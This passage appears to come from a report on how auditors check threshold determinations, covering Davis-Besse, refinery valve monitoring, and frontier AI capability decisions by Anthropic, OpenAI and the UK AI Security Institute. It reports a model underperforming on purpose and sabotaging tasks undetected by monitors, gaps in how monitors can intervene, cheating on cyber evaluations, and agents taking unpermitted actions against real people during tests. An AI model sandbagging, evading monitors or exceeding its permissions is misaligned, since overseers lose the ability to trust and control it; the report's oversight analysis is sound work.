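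An auditor can test an explanation like this by asking what else would be true if it were right. Boric acid is white, so the rust colour meant that steel was corroding somewhere. Repairing the flanges should have stopped the clogging, yet by late 2001 crews were changing the monitor's filters about every other day. Inspecting the bare metal would have settled the question. Engineers had proposed larger inspection openings in the structure around the head as early as 1990, but the operator kept postponing the work.

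In September 2002, the NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. It criticised the operator for not following up the signs, and the NRC for failing to put together information that it had or could have had. Inspectors stationed at the plant knew about several of the symptoms, and the photograph was in the plant's own files. They didn't need a better instrument to compare the filter changes, the cooler cleaning and the deposits and ask whether one cause explained them all. Maintenance logs and purchase orders can therefore give an auditor better evidence than the official indicator, since nobody writes them with the threshold in mind.

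In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait for its next refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The NRC's Inspector General later found that the agency seemed to have informally set itself an unreasonably high burden, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The legal question was whether the NRC still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the Inspector General's conclusions, but whatever the agency's motives, the difference between the two standards matters because nobody could have proved in the autumn of 2001 whether the reactor head was corroding.

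### How the burden of proof changes the answer

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 50% pass rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model passes 42 out of 100. The estimate is below the threshold, but 100 tasks are only a sample. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100), or about 9.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval (the range of true pass rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 32% to about 52%.

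With 42 passes, part of the interval is above 50%, but not all of it. The developer therefore has to respond in full if the commitment applies whenever the threshold "cannot be ruled out", but doesn't have to do anything if it applies only when the threshold is "shown to be reached", because that requires the whole interval to be above 50%.

| Passes out of 100 | "Shown to be reached" | "Cannot be ruled out" |
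|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | No response | No response |
| 41 to 59 | No response | Response |
| 60 or more | Response | Response |

The two rules give different results for 19 of the possible scores, and these are the most likely scores for a model near the threshold. A model whose true pass rate is exactly 50% would score 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so the first rule would almost always miss it. It would miss even a model with a true rate of 60% nearly half the time. The second rule would often require the response for models below the threshold. It would do so in roughly six tests out of ten for a model with a true rate of 42%, and in about one out of eight for a model at 35%.

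The rules also give the operator different incentives to keep testing. If the model passes 84 of 200 tasks, the same pass rate as before, the top of the interval falls to about 49%, which rules out the threshold. An operator that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to run the extra tasks under the "cannot be ruled out" rule. It has no such reason under "shown to be reached", because a small, noisy test is less likely to show that the model has reached the threshold.

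An interval like this covers only sampling error. If the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the true rate could be well above 52%, and running more tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. The auditor should therefore ask which rule the operator used, when it chose that rule, and what allowance it made for weak elicitation.

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show how much such an allowance can matter. On 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, the model scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a success. OpenAI used the higher figure, which put three of its four tests above their thresholds, and concluded that it should treat the model as High in biology as a precaution.

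### Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 determination for Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually easy to reconstruct because the company published much of its reasoning and METR later examined some of the material behind it. Under the threshold then in force, a model had to be able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The threshold about doubling the pace of progress came later that month, with the rewritten policy.

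According to the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, Anthropic's specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided whether the model had reached the threshold. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, staff cautiously used the highest score that any version of the model had reached during training.

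The first problem is the evidence Anthropic relied on. It had set benchmark scores in advance, and a model that scored below them was clearly short of the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. This didn't show that it could replace a researcher, because the benchmarks used short tasks and the threshold concerned long, open-ended work, but the tests could no longer rule the threshold out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools.

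METR saw the survey questions and found that summary too generous. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the main question asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 people surveyed gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question.

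Nobody asked the people who had given the lowest answer whether they had misunderstood too. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, if staff recheck only the inconvenient answers, they correct errors in only one direction.

The lowest answer option was also very high, at "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Sixteen such answers would support saying that the staff thought the model was probably below the threshold, but not that they had ruled out its being above it. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers. METR recommended an option for chances below 1%, neutral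 wording and more respondents.

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own testing and partly on the months in which people had used the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had those months of experience when it made its determination in February. On METR's account, then, the determination was probably right but poorly supported at the time. An auditor should record both findings, because equally weak evidence could lead to a wrong determination about the next model.

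Outside readers noticed the weakness at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted the decision to release the model but thought that the system for reaching it had broken down. Anthropic itself disclosed some of the other gaps. Under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this had created a significant risk, but an auditor would want a log of what the model changed and the name of the person who checked each change. Anthropic also disclosed evidence that could support the opposite conclusion about the threshold. An experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance on one test, and some respondents thought the model would meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools.

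### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was more capable. Crossing the research threshold would have required a security standard, which Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a reasoned case that Anthropic had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. The sabotage report was meant to meet the second requirement.

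Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been reached, but it still did roughly what it would have had to do if it had been. The survey therefore matters much less, because a wrong determination would have changed little if the report met the policy's standard.

Auditors then examine the operator's report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* bases its case on experience with earlier models, tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour, and a claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, but said that more analysis would have helped in places. METR also reviewed a revised version from 3 March, but recommended that readers use its review of the 11 February version, the one it first received. Auditors should also use the original version, because a version that the operator improved after outside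 criticism isn't evidence of what the operator knew before.

According to the system card, the report was already prepared when the model launched, but Anthropic published it later, on 10 February. An auditor would ask for the draft that the chief executive had at the time of the decision.

### The biology determination for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2, its threshold for models that can replace rare experts in novel chemical and biological weapons, have followed a similar pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept its earlier biological safeguards in the public version. In November it judged that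 Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either.

By the time of the Mythos 5.1 determination, the evidence came mainly from people working with the model. MCNAIR observed in its review that most of the case depended on exercises with experts and non-experts, and on the model's failure to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card's description of a similar exercise. Teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done it in that time without the model, and in another 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the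 model made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating how new a small variation was.

The time saved had nearly doubled, while feasibility stayed low. Whether the threshold was reached depends on how much weight each measure gets. Although thezvi agreed that it was not reached, he asked what higher number would have triggered it. Without writing down an answer beforehand, Anthropic could interpret almost any result short of a disaster as another modest improvement. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

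A second possibility to check is that the tools held the teams back, so that the exercise partly measured the tools. Teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic attributed some of these to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. A well-funded attacker might build better tools. The auditor could ask for the list of problems and have the affected teams repeat the task once engineers had fixed them. If the feasibility score stayed at 3, the determination would be much stronger.

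### OpenAI's sequence for Astra

With Astra, OpenAI applied the opposite burden of proof and acted because it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based that conclusion on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | What an auditor would ask for |
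|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical, and pauses Astra activities that fall short of stricter security | The signed determination and a list of every activity then running |
| 18 August | A "significant number" of workloads are still paused | The date and approver of each restart |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra | The security standard in force that day, and the checks against it |
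| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | Both decisions, separately dated, with the evidence for each |
| 3 September | It releases Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days | The final approval and any conditions attached |

The two posts differ on the first date, that of the determination. The post of 7 August dated the conclusion to "last night", while OpenAI's post of 18 August dated it to 7 August. The difference is trivial here, but a deadline that runs from the determination needs a single starting time.

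An auditor also has to distinguish between two pauses. In response to the threshold, OpenAI stopped Astra activities that didn't meet the new security requirements. It also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, but that was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds some independent support, reporting that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

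The order of the last three dates leaves it unclear whether OpenAI ended the pause too early. At Critical, development must halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before announcing the designation, and said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place. The order is fine if those requirements were the Critical standard. But if OpenAI settled that standard only with the designation, it resumed the run while it still couldn't rule Critical out, and the pause ended too early. Dated internal documents would quickly show which of these happened.

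The evidence for the designation itself is strong. Astra got full marks on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new test from recent ones. Its experts also had Astra attack a browser without guidance. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. OpenAI found an innocent explanation for the result, tested it and recorded the answer, which is how an operator should consider an alternative reading. It also made the designation even though Irregular, an outside security lab, had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

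### Whether Astra's safeguards met the standard

OpenAI has published less evidence for its second determination, that its safeguards had "sufficiently" minimised the risk by the time of release. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, partly because the details could help attackers.

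The summary reports a lot of testing. Without the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four private firms, given more access than ordinary users have, looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. In tests designed to draw the model into attacking surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, the predecessor attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

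Other evidence weighed against OpenAI's decision that the threshold was not reached. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks. OpenAI put fixes in place and was still testing them against new variations, so an auditor would ask which fixes had passed a retest by 3 September. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The monitor on the public version runs at the same time as the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. For some types of request, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

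Most of the favourable figures compare Astra with the previous model, and they are convincing evidence that the safeguards had improved. But a Critical model is also more dangerous than its predecessor, and OpenAI has published no figure for how often a safeguard may fail at that level, so there is no basis for calling 91.5% a pass or a fail. An auditor with access to the Safeguards Report should look for a standard written before the results came in. If there isn't one, the fair conclusion is that the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient on substantial evidence, but had no prior standard against which anyone can check that judgement.

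On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that the absence of observed failures in its behaviour tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The auditor should find out whether the people who approved the release had been given that caveat. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that the model had been through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to the safety measures. This is some evidence that the safeguards are adequate, but officials can decline to ask for changes without finding that the safeguards meet OpenAI's own standard.

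### The costs of precautionary activation

When it is doubtful whether a threshold has been reached, activating the commitment as a precaution is usually the right answer if the response takes little effort. A sabotage report takes some of Anthropic's staff time, but safeguards that block users impose a larger burden, much of it on people who have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time, with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work and ordinary research can look alike. Astra's restrictions affect computer security in the same way. Software defenders often need to write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful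 cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also stop long-running tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI says the stricter requirements brought great cost and delays to research inside the company.

How much doubt justifies imposing safeguards early depends on how much damage leaving out needed ones would do. Suppose leaving out safeguards the model needed would do 20 times as much damage as imposing safeguards it didn't need. Acting early is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. At a ratio of 3 to 1, it is worthwhile only above 25%. Nobody knows the real ratio for a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, but most people would put it well above 20. This is another reason to object to a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%", since that answer doesn't show whether the chance is high enough to justify acting.

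An operator that responds "as a precaution" never has to say whether the threshold was reached, and it may feel free to withdraw a voluntary measure. The record of a precautionary response should therefore contain everything that a positive finding requires, plus the evidence that would end the precaution and a date for reviewing it. OpenAI has done part of this for biology by saying that laboratory studies of how much its models help people might change its mind.

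According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's filters on the public version of the November model blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than those on the version before it, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Both can be true if the filters got better at recognising harmless questions. To check, an auditor would run the same set of dangerous requests through the old and new filters and compare how many each one stops.

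## Repeating the operator's measurements

An auditor who reconstructs a determination still takes the operator's readings as given. If a leak rate or a test score was wrong, staff would have reached the wrong decision even if they reasoned carefully from it. Somebody has to repeat the measurement to check the figure.

Repeating a measurement takes time and money, so auditors need a reason to do it. Records usually show whether and when staff took a measurement and who signed for it. They show little about technique, because a log entry looks the same whether the technician spent two seconds or a minute on a valve. A second measurement is most worthwhile when the reading depends on skill, when a low reading saves the operator work, or when the result is close to the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes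 a similar approach to AI tests, in which outside testers mostly repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a decision threshold.

The thing being measured must also still exist in the same condition. Nobody can now measure how fast the Davis-Besse reactor was leaking in 2001, and a refinery valve that leaked in March may have a new seal by June. AI models are easier to retest because a developer can keep a copy of the exact version it tested. An auditor should ask early whether the developer kept one.

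### Leaking valves at US refineries

The best-documented case of an authority repeating operators' measurements comes from oil refining. A typical refinery or chemical plant has about 7,400 valves, and the largest have 46,000, according to a leak detection guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2014). As the seals wear out, vapours that contribute to smog escape around the valve stems. Federal rules require plants to check their valves at set intervals and repair leaks by a deadline. Under the prescribed procedure, Method 21, a technician holds the probe of a gas analyser against the point where the valve could leak, waits for a steady reading, and records a leak if the concentration is above a set level.

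Most of these rules let a plant check less often if few valves leak. When under 2% of the valves in a process unit (one section of the plant) are leaking, checks drop from four a year to one. The operator takes the readings that decide whether the unit is below this threshold. A technician who misses leaks spares the plant the repairs and also three-quarters of the next year's checks. Less frequent checks allow more pollution. EPA estimates that monthly checks cut emissions from a refinery's gas valves by 88%, and quarterly checks by only 70%.

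EPA's National Enforcement Investigations Center sent its own teams to 17 refineries to check valves that the companies were already monitoring. EPA's enforcement alert *Proper Monitoring Essential to Reducing 'Fugitive Emissions'* (1999) reports that the teams found 2,372 leaks among 47,526 valves (5.0%), while the companies had reported 2,266 among 170,717 (1.3%).

The alert identifies the refineries only by letter. These five show the range:

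| Refinery | Leak rate the company reported | Leak rate EPA found |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| H | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| F | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| L | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| M | 1.0% | 11.5% |

EPA's rate was higher than the company's at all 17 refineries, and more than ten times the company's at three of them. Thirteen refineries had reported an overall rate below 2%, and EPA measured a rate above 2% at ten of those. This doesn't prove that the ten were checking too rarely, because the rule applies to each process unit and not to the refinery as a whole. But EPA does record that some refineries had to return to quarterly checks after its results.

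The alert doesn't say how EPA chose the refineries and valves, or how much time passed between the companies' readings and its own. If the teams went straight to the dirtiest units, 5.0% would be too high for the plants as a whole. Refinery D is the best evidence against this, because EPA's figure there was almost the same as the plant's, so its method didn't always produce a high one. The facilities also confirmed the rate EPA found. EPA's industry-wide estimate of 80 million pounds of extra emissions a year is less certain because it assumes that the 17 refineries were typical.

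EPA thought the companies were probably not following Method 21. It cited a study by the San Francisco Bay Area's air quality regulator, which found that technicians missed 57% of the leaks above 500 parts per million if they held the probe one centimetre from the valve instead of against it. That could explain a large part of the gap. With 5% of valves leaking, a team that missed 57% of them would report about 2.2%. The companies reported 1.3%, so there were probably other causes as well, although the comparison is rough because many refineries counted only leaks above 10,000 parts per million. EPA doesn't accuse anyone in the alert of inventing readings, but it lists other common violations that would also cause leaks to be missed, such as calibrating the analyser with the wrong gas or an expired one, and leaving equipment out of the monitoring programme.

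EPA followed the alert with enforcement. In *Proper Monitoring Essential to Reducing "Fugitive Emissions"* (2004), Flanders, an environmental consultant, describes a series of settlements over the previous four years, each covering many of a company's plants. In the guide, first published in 2007, EPA still described noncompliance as significant and widespread, and told companies to expect more inspections. The guide's model programme includes audits, data quality checks, tests for calibration drift in the analyser, and ways to hold monitoring contractors to account. The problem extends beyond refineries. In an alert about landfills, a large source of methane, EPA (2024) reported that more than 100 inspections over three years had found recurring failures, including improper monitoring.

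### How many valves to check

EPA checked thousands of valves at most of these refineries. An auditor with a smaller budget needs to know how few would do.

Suppose a plant reports that 1% of its valves leak. An auditor picks 200 at random and finds 8 leaking. If the report were true, the auditor would expect about 2. The chance of finding 8 or more is

P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), summing over k = 0 to 7,

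which comes to about 0.001, or 0.1%. The auditor can be confident that the reported rate was wrong, at least on the day of the visit.

The sample is much less informative about what the right figure is. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, which includes the 2% threshold. A plant where exactly 2% of valves leaked would produce 8 or more leaks in such a sample about one time in 20. The evidence that the report is wrong is therefore very strong, but the evidence that the plant owes quarterly checks is only fairly strong. The auditor should state these as two findings, because the operator may reasonably contest the second but has no good answer to the first.

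A larger sample can detect a smaller discrepancy. In the table below, the plant again reports 1%, and the auditor challenges the report only if a plant with a true report would have less than a 1% chance of showing at least as many leaks as the auditor found.

| Valves checked | Leaks needed to challenge the report | Chance of a challenge if 2% really leak | If 3% leak | If 5% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
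| 50 | 4 | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| 200 | 7 | 11% | 39% | 88% |
| 500 | 12 | 30% | 82% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 62% | 99% | Over 99% |

An auditor who sampled 50 valves would usually miss even a plant with five times as many leaks as it reported. With 200, the auditor would probably catch that plant but miss one with twice as many leaks as it reported. The size of the plant hardly matters, since a sample of 200 is about as informative for a plant with 46,000 valves as for one with 7,400.

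If none of 200 sampled valves is leaking, the plant's true leak rate could still be nearly 1.5%. These calculations also assume that valves leak independently of one another. In practice, valves in the same unit are often the same age and maintained by the same contractor, so 200 valves from one unit give less information about the plant's leak rate than 200 from across the plant.

### Choosing the valves, the day and the analyser

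The operator shouldn't pick the sample, since it could choose valves that are unlikely to leak. Drawing valves at random from the plant's equipment list mostly solves this problem, but it can't catch valves that the plant left off the list, so the auditor should also follow a few stretches of pipe and check that every valve on them is listed. Checking suspicious valves, such as those with a long history of repairs, is a better way to find leaks than random selection. But the auditor has to leave those results out of the estimated leak rate, or the plant can fairly object that the valves were chosen because they seemed likely to leak.

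Advance notice gives the plant time to tighten its valves, which reduces emissions but prevents the auditor from measuring how much the valves normally leak. Unannounced visits avoid this problem, though visitors to a hazardous site need an escort and a safety briefing, so some delay at the gate is normal. A reasonable compromise is to announce the visit but keep the list of valves to be tested secret until that morning, since a plant can't easily service 7,400 valves in a week. This doesn't work for a reactor's water balance or any other single-number indicator, because the plant already knows what the auditor will measure.

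Bringing a separate analyser protects the auditor against a badly calibrated one at the plant, but it also lets the operator blame any difference on the equipment. Measuring the same valve with both analysers shows whether the equipment is the cause. If the plant's analyser also reads high when the auditor holds it properly, the technician's method was at fault. If only the auditor's reads high, one of the two needs recalibrating, and testing both with reference gas will show which. Plant staff should watch and sign for each reading to avoid later disputes.

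The auditor also has to count leaks in the same way as the plant. Several refineries in EPA's alert used a limit of 500 parts per million, which is stricter than the 10,000 in the regulations. If an auditor counts at 500 and the plant counts at 10,000, the auditor will find more leaks even if the plant measured perfectly. A long delay between the two measurements can also make the counts differ, because valves wear out and crews repair them in the meantime. Repeating measurements can also check the auditors themselves, as it did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

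### What a repeat test of an AI model needs

AI testing has no Method 21, so the auditor first has to decide whether to run the developer's test again or a different one.

Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in how staff ran it, bias in the scoring, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that this is often hard to achieve. Some techniques are trade secrets, some computing infrastructure can't safely leave the company, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

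An exact repeat also reproduces any fault in the test's design. If EPA's teams had copied the refineries' technique, including any gap between the probe and the valve, they would have found far fewer leaks. So after repeating the developer's test, an auditor should run a second one, making a greater effort to bring out what the model can do. The quality of that second test depends largely on four things.

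The auditor needs a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse. A refusal can look like inability, as it did in OpenAI's biology tests of Astra. The Frontier Model Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may be helpful. That seems too weak for a test of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, since an auditor who tests a version with the safeguards in place could measure them instead of the capability.

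The auditor also needs good elicitation, which includes scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task) and people who know the subject well enough to notice when the model is close to completing the task.

Computing power is the third requirement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, notes that standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent can use. When it raised the caps, the models' measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve both changed. An auditor who gives the model less time and computing than the developer did will tend to get a lower score, which biases the repeat test towards finding that the model is below the threshold.

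The last requirement is that the auditor run each test enough times. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries. If 30% was the model's true success rate, an auditor who stopped after three tries would have seen only failures about a third of the time. AISI has since released a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable. An auditor who uses such a tool should fix the stopping rule beforehand, for the same reason that an operator shouldn't repeat a test until it gets the result it wants.

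In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an auditor should check successes too, by reading the record of what the model did as well as the score. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, which is another reason to treat a low score with caution.

Repeat tests carry their own risks. AISI describes running seven models through two simulated networks, 122 times in all. During routine testing of this kind, it found that AI agents had taken sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test systems. A developer therefore has reason to hesitate before handing over a model without safeguards, and an auditor needs to be able to show that the test environment is secure before asking for one. If the developer still refuses, the auditor should record that the determination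 rests on the developer's tests alone.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test that met most of these requirements. With help from SpecterOps, a US security firm, it had spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. In AISI's earlier simulations, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find its own.

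Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division, which an attacker can reuse to take control of the division's Windows systems. AISI gave the models this goal without hints, switched off their cyber safeguards and internet access, and monitored them separately to keep them within the test.

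AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $2,000, which is less than an auditor would spend building the network.

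AISI was open about the test's limits, most of which made the attack easier than a real one.

| Feature of the test | Probable effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| A fault in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Easier |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team watched or responded | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Easier |
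| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
| The models had no internet access and no human guidance | Harder |

The router fault matters most because it meant the models in effect started inside the network. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

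AISI thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it has reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and better scaffolding or a bigger budget might have raised performance. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two models have now solved it on every attempt, so the test can compare their capabilities only by speed and cost.

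Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from a different test of the same model. On real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium", 39% of the "Hard" and none of the "Elite". The rise from Medium to Hard suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. An auditor with only Irregular's figures might have been unsure whether GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, though one with only AISI's figures probably wouldn't have been.

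CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI considers its findings to support OpenAI's assessment that both models meet the Critical threshold. The findings fit the threshold reasonably well, since one of the two ways to reach Critical is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. It is debatable how hardened the target was, given the router and the missing security team. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. This response is relevant to how dangerous the public version is, but not to whether the model has the ability.

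The tests don't show whether OpenAI, or any other developer, has missed a threshold. OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, so a strong result could only support that designation. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a real check, because OpenAI had rated that model only High and several experts doubted the rating after the Hugging Face breach. Sol's failure at Zero Energy is some evidence for OpenAI's rating, but the test covered only one network and one kind of attack. Repeated failure also doesn't rule out real ability, since a model that succeeded one time in five would still fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time.

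To look for thresholds that developers have missed, AISI would have to test models soon after their developers judge them to be just below a threshold, and say before testing what result would contradict that judgment. AISI expects to test models from other developers in future. The most informative models to test would be those whose developers found the decision close.

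## Looking for signs of avoidance in reported figures

Repeating a measurement requires access to the plant or the model. An auditor who has only the operator's reported figures can still look for patterns that honest measurement rarely produces, such as too many readings just under the limit, or gaps in the record on days when a high reading was likely. Each pattern can have innocent causes, so none proves avoidance. But the checks cost little, so an auditor with a small budget can use them to decide where to send inspectors.

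### Readings that pile up just below a limit

Suppose a plant reports a leak rate every day against a limit of 1.00. The auditor needs the individual readings, since averages would hide the pattern, and sorts them into narrow intervals. The last interval below the limit, from 0.95 to 1.00, holds 60 readings, and the first one above it, from 1.00 to 1.05, holds 20. Leak rates vary for many small reasons, so a smooth distribution would put about 40 in each. If each of the 80 readings were equally likely to fall on either side, the number below would have a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.47, which gives

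z = (60 − 40) ÷ 4.47 ≈ 4.5.

Chance alone would produce a surplus this large in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples. If the 20 readings missing from above the limit are the 20 extra ones below it, roughly half the readings that should have been just over the limit ended up just under it.

The result depends on assuming 40 readings on each side of the limit. Most plants run well below their limits, so readings get rarer as they rise, and honest reporting might give 45 below and 35 above. In that case z falls to about 3.4, which is still strong evidence. Economists usually account for this decline by fitting a curve to the readings on each side of the limit and comparing the heights of the two curves at the limit.

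Staff who see a reading of 0.96 and tighten a valve will produce more accurate readings that fall below the limit. If their control is imprecise, those readings will form a broad hump below the limit, with no sudden drop at it, so a sudden drop is more suspicious than a hump. But an automatic valve that closes at 0.99 would also produce a sudden drop, without any dishonesty. So would rounding 1.02 down to 1.0. Repeating any test that comes out high and recording only the last result, which some technicians would call good practice, would have the same effect. The auditor should therefore ask how precisely staff can control the quantity and whether they log repeated tests.

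### Air quality in Chinese cities

In the 2000s, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and reported it daily to the central government, which counted days with a pollution index of 100 or less as "blue-sky days". From 2006 to 2010, a city got the full 20 points for air quality in a national ranking if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those levels, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. The ranking counted towards officials' promotion.

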